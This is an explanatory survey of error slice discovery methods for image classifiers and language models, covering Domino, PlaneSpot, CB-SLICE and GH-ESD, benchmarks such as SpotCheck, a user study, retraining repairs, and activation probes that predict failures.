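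Suppose two slices are equally large and an input's embedding fits slice A four times as well as slice B. The label is equally likely in both, but the model's wrong prediction has a probability of 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B. With *γ* = 0, the input has an 80% probability of belonging to A. With *γ* = 1, the odds are 4 × 0.2 to 1 × 0.6, so the probability of A falls to 57%. With *γ* = 10, the setting that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the threefold difference in the prediction's probability becomes a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the input almost certainly belongs to B. This exponent is less extreme than it looks because differences in embedding fit also multiply. Domino compresses long embeddings to 128 dimensions, and a slice that fits 10% better in each dimension fits about 200,000 times better overall.

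Domino starts with clusters that each come mostly from one cell of the confusion matrix, which tends to keep false positives and false negatives apart. It fits 25 slices and returns those in which the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of labels. To describe a slice, it takes the slice's average embedding and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. This gives a centred profile with the class as its reference, and Domino selects the phrase whose text embedding best matches that profile. The phrases come from a prepared list, such as 10,000 common English words inserted into "a photo of", so Domino cannot name a property that is missing from the list.

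Eyuboglu and colleagues planted error slices in 1,235 settings that used photographs, chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. To create the slices, they made a subclass rare in the training data, mislabelled part of it, or tied the correct answer to an irrelevant property. Domino identified the planted slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the first phrase it selected was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

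Domino's success rate of 36% may understate how often it finds real error slices, because a trained model can also have slices that nobody planted. But when the planted fault was an irrelevant correlation in photographs, returning the cells of the confusion matrix worked better than Domino's mixture model. For example, if a network recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it, many of the patients with a collapsed lung but no drain will already be together in the cell for missed cases.

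Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, also use CLIP, but train a linear classifier for each class instead of clustering. The classifier predicts from an image's CLIP embedding whether the original network will get the image right. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary runs from typical successes to typical failures, and the images furthest along it show what the failures share. To find a caption, they subtract the embedding of a generic phrase, "a photo of a person", from that of a specific one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache", and measure how far the difference points towards failure.

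In one test, a network was trained to tell old faces from young ones on data in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test images but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. In another test, Jain and colleagues removed most of one subclass, such as beavers, from each of the 20 broad categories in CIFAR-100. The caption for that subclass ranked first out of five in 80% of the categories, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

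If the linear classifier cannot predict errors on new images, the errors probably have no simple common pattern. Clustering lacks this check because it returns clusters whether or not the errors share a pattern. But the linear classifier uses a single direction, so it cannot represent two opposite reasons for failure. In the earlier example, with failures at [6, 0] and [0, 6] and successes at [3, 3], no straight line separates the failures from the successes, but a mixture model with three clusters would separate them perfectly.

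| Method | Embedding | How errors enter | Number of groups | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Model's own last hidden layer | Not directly | Silhouette score, then further division | By inspection |
| Spotlight | Model's own last hidden layer | Maximises the average loss | As many as the user wants, with a minimum size | By inspection or frequent words |
| PlaneSpot | Model's own last hidden layer, in two dimensions | Confidence as an extra coordinate | Bayesian information criterion | By inspection |
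| Domino | CLIP or similar | Labels and predictions in the mixture model | 25, then a selection | Best-matching phrase |
| Failure directions | CLIP | Linear classifier trained on errors | One direction per class | Best-matching caption |

### Which embedding to use

Sohoni and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using the failing model's own activations. A network computes its answer from its last hidden layer alone. If two subclasses of a class had the same distribution of activations there, the network would have the same error rate on both. A subclass with a higher error rate must therefore be at least partly separate in that layer, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the greater the separation must be.

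However, partly separate groups do not always form distinct clusters, because the difference between them may be small compared with everything else that varies between the inputs. Eyuboglu and colleagues kept Domino's clustering the same and changed only the embedding. On photographs, the failing model's own activations did worst. They measured precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten highest-ranked inputs that belong to the planted slice. For trained models, it was nearly 15 percentage points lower with the model's own activations than with CLIP or with BiT, a general-purpose image model. The gap was much smaller for slices that came from an irrelevant correlation, which makes sense because a network that relies on an irrelevant feature, such as a chest drain, has to represent it.

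Jain and colleagues point to memorisation as another problem. A network that fits its training data perfectly may have memorised each of the few old women in it individually. Old women in new photographs then produce quite different activations, so they no longer form a single group.

Whether another model's embedding works better than the network's own activations depends on the data set. On CelebA, using BiT's embedding raised the precision of GEORGE's cluster of blond men from 14% to 93%, and retraining on the new clusters brought accuracy on the worst subclass to 87%. On the three other data sets, GEORGE did better with the network's own activations. CLIP is a poor choice for specialised images such as X-rays, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained separate models on pairs of X-rays and radiologists' reports. They warn that an embedding learned from the web may carry social biases into the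 slices.

Clustering a classifier's own activations can miss different failing groups than clustering CLIP embeddings. Suppose a bird classifier fails on herons behind mesh and on herons in fog because both hide the outline of the neck. If the two kinds of picture produce the same activations, clustering those activations gives one mixed group that is hard to describe, while CLIP embeddings would probably separate mesh from fog. Now suppose the classifier reacts to a faint pattern left by one brand of camera. Its activations may separate those pictures, while CLIP embeddings may not capture the pattern. D'Eon and colleagues raise the related concern that a model's biased representation could cause their method to miss an important problem.

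It therefore makes sense to try both for diagnosis. Grouping inputs with CLIP can show which ones fail together, but not what happens inside the failing network. The analyst still has to record that network's activations for the group and compare them with those for similar inputs that the network gets right. If the mesh and fog pictures have the same activation profile, the same fault may cause both failures even though the pictures look different.

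The choice of layer has received less attention. GEORGE, Spotlight and PlaneSpot all use the last hidden layer, where differences between classes are usually strongest and details of the image may have faded. D'Eon and colleagues also had to choose a token for their question-answering model and were unsure which to use. They chose a special token whose vector is often used to summarize the text, and found little structure beyond broad topics.

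### Newer methods

Several newer methods try to describe a group as part of the search for it. *LADDER* (2024), for instance, defines an error slice by an attribute its images lack. Under its definition, a network is biased on an attribute if it performs better on images that have it, such as images of collapsed lungs that show a chest tube. The method takes the difference between the mean embeddings of a class's correctly and wrongly classified images, and matches it to text to identify what the failures lack. Like any comparison of means, this can fail when a class has several unrelated kinds of error.

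Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that descriptions from CLIP have no direct connection to the failing model's reasoning. They avoid the problem by analysing concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts, such as "red" or "medium size", and then work out the class from those predictions alone. Their method has three steps:

1. For each concept, set its value to present and then to absent, and measure how much the predicted class changes. Keep the concepts that have the largest effect on misclassified inputs.
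2. Cluster only the misclassified inputs, using the model's scores for these concepts. Additional terms in the clustering encourage members of a slice to share both the true concepts and the predicted ones.
3. Describe each slice by the concepts that most affect whether an input belongs to it, and note whether the model predicted them correctly.

The last step distinguishes two kinds of fault. In one test, the model had to add two handwritten digits. One slice contained sums in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2, so it got the concept itself wrong. More examples of unusual 3s might fix this. In another slice, the model recognised both 1s but still gave the wrong sum. Konforti and colleagues had coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s in the data red, but the pairs in this slice were not red. More pairs of 1s in other colours might fix this fault.

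The table shows their precision-at-10 results for models that learned the concepts before the classes. MetaShift contains images of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors.

| Data set | Domino | GEORGE | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

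Konforti and colleagues think that CB-SLICE does well partly because it clusters only the errors, where difficult groups make up a larger share than in the whole data set. The method needs a concept bottleneck model, and they acknowledge that gaps or mistakes in the model's list of concepts could make CB-SLICE less effective.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for errors on individual objects within an image. An object detector may find four cars and miss a bicycle, so marking the whole image as an error would make the pattern harder to see. It is also hard to capture relations such as "a bicycle partly hidden by a person" with clusters. GH-ESD therefore reverses the usual order and starts with descriptions. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, using general knowledge and captions of sample images. A second model, which handles both images and text,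 scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each condition. GH-ESD keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on more than 12,000 images for which three researchers had defined 21 kinds of detection error. GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best competitor, HiBug2, which searches combinations of simple tags. GH-ESD also produced far fewer slices, 102 against 3,666. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because they had replaced all predictions outside the defined error groups with correct answers. GH-ESD can find only what the language model proposes, and it does not use the detector's activations, so explaining the errors would take a separate step.

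They also compared methods on whole-image classification. In NICO++, the third data set in the table, 90% of the pictures of each kind of object had the same type of background.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure directions | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Domino scores a perfect 1.00 on Waterbirds here, but Konforti and colleagues measured 0.72, and 0.53 on an ordinary network. They took their validation images from the training set, where birds on the wrong background are rare, and chose Domino's number of slices by silhouette score. Either choice may have lowered their scores. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the method and data set have the same names.

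Groups can also be formed from logs of what a system did. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups test cases for a language model that repairs software, using measurements from its logs such as how much it moves back and forth between exploring, editing and testing the code. The model succeeded or failed more consistently within these groups than within groups from two standard clustering methods.

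All of these methods form groups without human help. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) adds an analyst who answers a limited number of questions. In its example, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. The analyst might suspect that the model confuses cold places with northern ones. The algorithm would then propose another case, such as whether a move from Ulaanbaatar to Paris goes north or south, and the analyst would confirm whether it is the same kind of error. Each answer helps train a small classifier to recognise members of the group.

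They tried this on online comments from a toxic-language data set, using activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Asking for labels on the comments where the small classifier was least confident worked best. For comments that readers had marked with "disagree", a small neural network trained on the model's activations reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. A simpler linear classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels using sparse autoencoder features, and 81.0% with 3,500 labels using the activations directly.

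The accuracy figures are hard to judge without knowing how common the slice is. If 80% of the comments lay outside it, a classifier that always predicted "no" would be 80% accurate. The figures also measure how well the classifier recognises the slice, not whether the language model makes more errors there. Comments about women or Christians were easy to recognise after a few hundred labels, probably because they share certain words. For slices defined by readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", accuracy sometimes improved little even with almost 1,000 labels.

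## Do automatically found groups lead people to correct diagnoses?

Suppose a slice discovery method searches the bird classifier's errors and returns 20 pictures of herons behind mesh. If a researcher planted that fault, for instance by mislabelling mesh pictures in the training data, they can easily count how many of the 20 belong to the planted slice. Without a planted fault, a person can still try to describe the group. The description might be wrong, so someone also has to measure the classifier's accuracy on other pictures of herons behind mesh. Methods that do well on one of these tests can do badly on another.

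### Recovering planted slices

Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a benchmark in which they know every error slice a network has. It generates simple pictures of shapes, and a network learns to detect whether a picture contains a square. To plant an error slice, such as "pictures with both a square and a circle", they give every training picture in it the wrong label. The trained networks were right about 99% of the time outside the planted slices and almost never inside them.

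In SpotCheck, a group counts toward a slice if at least 80% of the group's pictures belong to the slice. The method has found the slice if those groups together cover at least 80% of it. Suppose a slice contains 100 pictures. One group has 50 pictures, including 45 from the slice, and another has 45, including 40 of the slice's other pictures. Both groups count, and together they cover 85 of the slice's pictures, so the method has found it. A group of 60 with only 30 from the slice would not count, and it would be a false discovery if it matched no other slice.

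The researchers ran four methods on 100 networks with one to three planted slices each. One of the methods, Barlow, applies a decision tree to the embedding of another image model. The researchers then repeated the test on photographs from COCO, using slices such as "zebras" and "elephants with people" and lowering both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Slices found, shapes | False discoveries, shapes | Slices found, photographs |
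|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Even with the more lenient thresholds, every method found far fewer slices in photographs, and the best method missed about half. The false discovery rates exclude networks for which a method found nothing, so they may make the weaker methods look better than they are.

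Many of the failures on shapes happened because a method merged several slices into one group. All the methods did worse when a network had more slices, and most did worse when a slice was defined by more properties, which made it rarer. Slices that depended on the square's position in the picture were also harder to find.

PlaneSpot does best on a benchmark from its own developers, but not on every benchmark. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compared it with Domino, Spotlight and a new method on 886 settings published by Domino's developers. The new method came first and PlaneSpot last, with Domino usually ahead of Spotlight.

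The number of planted slices may explain part of this. According to Plumb and colleagues, the benchmark from Domino's developers has only one planted slice per model. When Plumb and colleagues ran their own test on photographs, Domino also beat PlaneSpot on models with a single, broadly defined slice, but PlaneSpot did better on models with several. An analyst who doesn't know how many faults a model has can't use either ranking to choose a method.

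Scores also depend on how much of a group the researcher examines. Besides precision-at-10, Konforti and colleagues measured what share of the whole group belonged to the known slice. For Domino on an ordinary network trained on Waterbirds, that share was 53% among the top ten images and 5% across the whole group. A person who looked only at the top images would get a misleadingly clear impression of the group.

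### Why known slices are an incomplete test

A real data set has too many describable subsets to check them all, so a group that matches no planted slice may be a false alarm or a natural fault that nobody knew about. *HiBug2* (2025), which introduces the tag-based method mentioned earlier, states, "Error slices have no ground truths." Plumb and colleagues could therefore calculate false discovery rates for shapes but not for photographs.

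Benchmarks can also favour methods that suit familiar faults. Waterbirds and CelebA each contain a well-known misleading correlation, and developers can adjust a method until it finds that correlation. On SpotCheck, the researchers tuned each method on 20 networks whose faults they knew. Two settings of Spotlight performed almost equally well on average, but they clearly differed in which slices they found, depending on how specific the slices were. Someone searching for an unknown fault has no correct answers to tune on, and the best setting for one fault may miss another.

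Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. A network trained on wrong labels learns to give wrong answers for a whole category, whereas a natural weakness may affect only some members of a category. Konforti and colleagues found groups that matched no known slice, such as the misread 3s described earlier, but could judge them only by inspection.

### What people conclude from the groups

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people who look at discovered groups draw correct conclusions about a model. They trained an image model to recognise the objects in COCO photographs and did not plant any faults. They chose five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and collected 60 groups, 12 for each object. Four of the 12 came from Domino (which clusters CLIP embeddings), four came from PlaneSpot (which clusters the model's own activations), and four were random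 samples of the model's errors.

The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each group. The screen showed 20 images from the group, with the errors outlined in red, and 40 random images of the same object for comparison. Participants described where they thought the model did worse, marked the images that fitted their description and rated how hard the group was to describe.

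This produced 180 hypotheses, which the researchers checked as follows:

1. Use CLIP to rank images of the object by how well they fit the hypothesis.
2. Inspect the top 80 by hand and keep up to 40 that really fit. Drop the hypothesis if there are fewer than 15.
3. Compare the model's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on the 100 images closest to a plain description, such as "a photo of broccoli".
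4. Count the hypothesis as correct if accuracy is at least 20 percentage points lower on the images that fit it.

Of the 136 remaining hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The other differences, including the one between Domino and PlaneSpot (*p* = 0.06), may be due to chance.

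People can form some correct hypotheses without any clustering, since 35% of those based on random errors were correct. Domino roughly doubled that rate, but about a quarter of the hypotheses based on its groups were still wrong, as were about half of those based on PlaneSpot's.

Participants found Domino and PlaneSpot groups easier to describe than random errors. On average, their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images for either method, compared with 9 for random errors. But descriptions that fitted more images were not more likely to be correct. The rank correlation between the number of fitting images and the drop in accuracy was only 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups.

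People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, such as one showing broccoli on pizza, and all three differed for 30%. The counting method favored agreement, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so.

Some of the disagreement may come from groups that contain more than one fault. Participants in a pilot study could write freely and often described two things at once, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes next to a striped animal. The main study asked for a single description. If a method has merged two slices, as often happened on SpotCheck, two people can each correctly describe a different one.

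### Why a coherent group can mislead

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods mislead people because they are designed to return groups with many errors. Suppose a model is right on 180 of 200 pictures of zebras with people. A method designed to find errors might return only the 20 failures. Someone who sees that these pictures all fit the description "zebras with people" would probably conclude that the model cannot handle such pictures, although it gets 90% of them right.

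This would explain why coherence did not predict correctness. The number of images in a group that fit a description shows how well the description matches the group, but not how the model performs on matching images outside it. The study did not test this explanation directly. Domino also takes errors into account and still led to the most correct hypotheses, so a preference for errors cannot be the only factor.

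Konforti and colleagues found a similar problem in Waterbirds. One of their groups contained land birds that the model had misclassified as water birds, many of them pictured beside a lake. But the model correctly classified about 80% of the land birds shown against water backgrounds, so the background alone did not explain the failures. The model had also wrongly classified the birds in this group as medium-sized, which is typical of water birds in this data set.

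The remedy is to collect both the successes and the failures that fit the description. Several of Johnson and colleagues' participants asked to see more images for this reason. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that does this for hypotheses an analyst already has. It uses a language model to find all the examples that meet a criterion, so the analyst can measure the error rate on the complete slice. SemSlicer is meant to complement slice discovery, which supplies the hypotheses.

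### How far the user study can be trusted

The percentages depend a good deal on how the researchers check a hypothesis. CLIP may rank images higher when the object is easy to see. The model recognised 88% of the broccoli in the 100 images that CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but only 58% in the whole test set. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with two other checks. One compared accuracy on images that fitted the hypothesis with accuracy on all images of the object. The other made the same comparison but selected images that fitted the hypothesis better than they fitted the object's name alone.

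| Groups shown | Main check | Compared with all images of the object | Different search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All hypotheses | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, and no column shows a relation between coherence and correctness. These findings are more reliable than any single percentage.

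Another limitation is that the 44 dropped hypotheses described situations that were rare in the data or hard to search for, which may be the faults that an analyst most needs help to find. Each participant also described several groups and each group had several descriptions, so the hypotheses were not fully independent and the true uncertainty is probably greater than reported. The study covers only one model and everyday photographs. A radiologist looking at X-rays might notice things that a computer science student would miss.

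Later work has tried to automate the checking. GH-ESD's statistical check, for example, rejected the description "very distant cars" because errors did not rise consistently as objects fitted it better. Zhang and colleagues then used a language model to classify whether each remaining description was related to one of the error groups that experts had defined. It classified 74% of GH-ESD's descriptions as related, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. Being related to one of these groups is an easier standard to meet than Johnson and colleagues' 20-point drop in accuracy, so these figures do not show that GH-ESD would mislead people less often than Domino.

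### Does retraining on the groups repair the model?

If a discovered group captures a real weakness, an engineer may be able to use it to improve the model. A common approach, and the last step of GEORGE, is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which retrains the network on whichever group it handles worst. Researchers can compare the results of retraining with the discovered groups and with the true ones.

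Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) compiled such results in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, including those for GEORGE and ExMap, which clusters heatmaps of the parts of each image that influenced the answer. Their own method, NCT, splits each class into inputs the network gets right and inputs it gets wrong, and trains a separate output for each. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

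| Data set | Ordinary training | GEORGE | ExMap | NCT | Group DRO with known groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 92.5% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 84.4% | 86.1% | 89.3% |
| Digits with few 8s | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 76.4% | – | 72.9% | 78.5% |

Many of these figures come from earlier papers with different training procedures, so small differences mean little. Still, training with discovered groups often gave most of the improvement that training with known groups did. On CelebA, NCT raised worst-group accuracy by 46 points but lowered average accuracy from 95.7% to 88.4%. On a skin cancer data set, training with either discovered or known groups was not clearly better than ordinary training.

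Garg and colleagues also show why simply separating errors from correct answers can work on such data. Suppose a network relies on a shortcut, such as the background, that gives the right answer for a share *ρ* of the inputs. Let *ε* be the share of inputs on which the network does not follow the shortcut. The share of errors that come from the small groups, where the shortcut fails, is then

(1 − *ε*)(1 − *ρ*) / [*ερ* + (1 − *ε*)(1 − *ρ*)].

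If *ρ* is 0.95 and *ε* is 0.02, small groups make up 5% of the data but 72% of the errors. If *ε* rises to 0.2, their share of the errors falls to 17%, and an error becomes weak evidence of group membership. Benchmarks with one strong shortcut are therefore favourable cases. The calculation also shows that retraining can succeed even if nobody has identified the shortcut, so an improvement does not prove that anyone's description of the fault was correct.

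Discovered groups did less well in a test with little data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried several repair methods on nine versions of five data sets. Most versions had only 800 training images, with eight in each of the smallest groups. They ran the repairs with the true groups and again with groups from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. SpRAy did not produce usable groups on four versions. The table averages the results for the other five versions, giving every group equal weight. Without repair, the average was 63.7%.

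| Repair method | True groups | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Retrain the last layer on equally large groups (DFR) | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Remove the shortcut's direction from the activations (P-ClArC) | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| Penalise sensitivity to that direction (RR-ClArC) | 79.1% | 75.8% |

These averages overstate the results because they leave out the cases where discovery failed. Some successful searches needed so much tuning that Delzer and Bender doubt whether someone who did not already know the shortcut could repeat them. On one medical data set, RR-ClArC raised the average from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true groups but lowered it to 68.8% with discovered groups. Most validation sets contained only two images from each of the smallest groups, which made it hard to choose the best version of a repaired model.

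Recovering a known slice does not guarantee a successful repair. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Domino and another method, FACTS, both had a precision-at-10 of 0.90 on CelebA. After the same kind of retraining, accuracy on the worst group was 82.7% with Domino's groups and 60.0% with those from FACTS. Precision-at-10 measures only the ten highest-ranked images in a group, and retraining uses many more.

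Zhang and colleagues also repaired an object detector that often missed bicycles partly hidden by people. Extra training on all pictures with bicycles raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving more weight to pictures that matched the discovered description raised it to 33.6. This is fairly good evidence that the description was useful, because the comparison separates the description's effect from that of extra training.

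Even a real difference between groups can be the wrong basis for a repair. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) discusses a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than the other. Balancing the training data by sex did not help. Later research found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as signs of disease. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes. Alloula and colleagues recreated similar situations in four data sets of images and text and trained 306 models with different groupings. Some groupings led to worse results than no repair.

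Retraining may also harm groups that the search has missed. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out that Group DRO has no direct control over a group left out of its objective. Suppose two versions of a model both have a 5% error rate on every known group, but one fails on 10% of a missed group and the other on 60%. Both score the same under Group DRO's objective, so training may produce either. But *HiBug2* reports that fixing one error slice also improved accuracy on slices that shared some of its tags, perhaps because they had a common cause.

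## What have group comparisons revealed about errors in language models?

A classifier gives one answer per input, but a language model writes its answer token by token, and each layer produces a new activation vector for each token. A model with 32 layers therefore produces 3,200 vectors for a 100-token answer. Before comparing groups of answers, an analyst has to choose a layer and a token position, or pool the activations by combining the values from several tokens into one.

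The groups are also harder to form. A model asked for the capital of Connecticut can name New Haven, name Boston, decline to answer, or give the right city and then add something false. These errors can't be sorted with a confusion matrix, so the analyst needs a rule for deciding which answers are wrong and often another for sorting the errors into types.

### How pooling can hide an error signal

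The most common way to pool activations is to average them over all tokens. Suppose a neuron's activation is on average 4 higher in wrong answers than in right ones, but only at the token that states the answer. Within each group, its activation has a standard deviation of 1 at every token. The effect size *d* at the answer token is then 4.

Averaging over *T* tokens shrinks the difference to 4/*T*. If the activations vary independently from token to token, the spread of the averages shrinks only to 1/√*T*, so *d* falls to 4/√*T*. If all the activations in an answer rise and fall together, for instance with its topic, the spread stays at 1 and *d* falls to 4/*T*.

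| Tokens averaged | Difference in means | *d*, tokens vary independently | *d*, tokens vary together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Averaging over a 100-token answer reduces a huge but localized effect to a small or negligible one. Taking the maximum over the tokens would preserve the effect better, but it also picks up unrelated peaks, which are more common in long answers. Averaging works well when the signal runs through the whole answer, as a sarcastic tone might, because the difference between the groups keeps its size while the independent variation cancels out.

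### Errors at the answer token

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of token matters when probing for errors. They sorted free-form answers from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters into right and wrong, then trained linear probes to tell the two groups apart. The exact answer is the part of a response that would change whether it is correct if it were changed, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They used a language model to find these tokens automatically.

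The table shows AUC for Mistral 7B Instruct. AUC is the probability that a probe gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

| Task | End of question | Last token of answer | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
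| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The advantage was smaller for trivia questions with Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the exact answer gave 0.83 and the last token gave 0.81. The signal at the end of the question can also be used to predict whether the model is likely to answer correctly, but it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the model gives both on different attempts at the same question.

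Orgad and colleagues then grouped the trivia questions by how the model answered each one over 30 attempts, and trained a probe to identify a question's group from a single answer.

| Behaviour over 30 attempts | AUC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Declines to answer at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Gives the same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
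| Gives a right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| Gives more than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

Repeated wrong answers are the closest to systematic errors, and they were the hardest type to recognise. This may be because the activations reflect how settled the model is on an answer more strongly than whether the answer is true.

A model's activations carry some information about truth that its usual output does not show. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 answers the model had generated for each question, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some types of question, including some that the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right.

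### Comparing runs feature by feature

A probe can separate failed runs from successful ones without showing how they differ. To describe the difference in words, analysts often compare the mean activation of each sparse autoencoder feature in failed and successful runs, rank the features by effect size and read the labels of the highest-ranked ones. Another language model usually writes each label after seeing texts that strongly activate the feature.

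A label describes what usually activates a feature, which may differ from what activated it in the runs being compared. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test of GPT-2 small, the feature most strongly linked to failure had a label about cryptographic keys, but the prompts that activated it mentioned ordinary keys. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* warns that the comparison can also select features that respond to a cue word such as "wait" rather than to reasoning.

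Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, compared features in CLIP, which classifies a picture by finding the class name whose embedding best matches it. They studied errors on ordinary pictures, on pictures they had corrupted with noise, blur or similar effects, and on pictures they had altered to fool the model. They averaged 49,152 features over all parts of each picture and kept the 300 most active.

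A small network that received these features separated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.94 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, 0.86 on CIFAR-100 and 0.81 on ImageNet. The best earlier method tested scored 0.92, 0.81 and 0.78. Distinguishing the three types of failure from one another and from correct answers was harder, with accuracy ranging from 73% to 88%.

To find out what changes when a model fails, Ma and colleagues took the 1,000 features most often active in each group. They called a feature class-specific if the ten pictures that activated it most came largely from one class. They measured this by label entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the ten pictures in each class. The entropy is 0 if all ten pictures come from the same class and about 3.3 (using base-2 logarithms) if each comes from a different class.

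| Group of pictures | Class-specific features | Ambiguous or style-related features |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 703 | 297 |
| Errors on ordinary pictures | 586 | 414 |
| Errors on corrupted pictures | 616 | 384 |
| Errors on attacked pictures | 627 | 373 |

When corruption made CLIP misclassify sports cars, a feature for open two-door cars was no longer among the most active. The columns for class-specific and ambiguous features always add up to 1,000, so the drop in one and the rise in the other are a single finding.

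The correct group includes many clean pictures, and corruption might change the features whether or not CLIP makes a mistake. A stricter test would compare misclassified corrupted pictures with correctly classified corrupted ones. However, the shift was largest for ordinary pictures, so corruption cannot be the whole explanation. Differences between classes might explain the whole shift, because CLIP may have fewer specific features for the classes it often misclassifies.

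Averaging over the whole image also discards the location of a fault. For attacks that place a disruptive patch on the image, Ma and colleagues located the fault by covering one region at a time and checking whether the predicted chance of a correct answer rose. Covering the suspect region corrected 81.2% of these failures on ImageNet.

### Failed and successful robot runs

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) applied a similar comparison to OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In a simulator, OpenVLA attempted ten household tasks from 50 starting positions each. It succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 runs, and its success rates ranged from 12% for putting two coffee pots on a stove to 80% for putting a book in a desk organiser.

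For each of 2,048 features, Rogers and colleagues took averages over 40 steps at a time and scored each run by its highest average. A run can last 520 steps, so an average over the whole run would dilute a brief fault. They then counted the successes among the 30 runs with the highest scores for each feature.

Feature 480 tended to be active when the robot had almost stopped moving near the object it was supposed to handle. Only one of the top 30 runs for this feature succeeded, and those runs came from four tasks. Feature 1578 was active while the robot carried an object to a basket, and 28 of its top 30 runs succeeded.

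Three other features also had only one success in their top 30 runs, but all of those runs came from the coffee-pot task, where 44 of 50 runs failed. Thirty runs picked at random from that task would include 3.6 successes on average, with about a 3% chance of one or none. Because the search covered 2,048 features, some could rank among the strongest signs of failure merely by being active in the hardest task. Comparing failures and successes within each task would avoid this confounder.

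The features did help predict failure early. Rogers and colleagues estimated when each failing run became unrecoverable by restoring saved states of the simulator and letting the model try four times from each. Before that point, a classifier using the features separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.71. The table shows the corresponding results for alarms.

| Predicted risk that triggers an alarm | Failures detected in time | Successful runs with a false alarm | Median warning |
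|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 64% | 190 steps |
| 70% | 55% | 25% | 160 steps |
| 90% | 33% | 14% | 70 steps |

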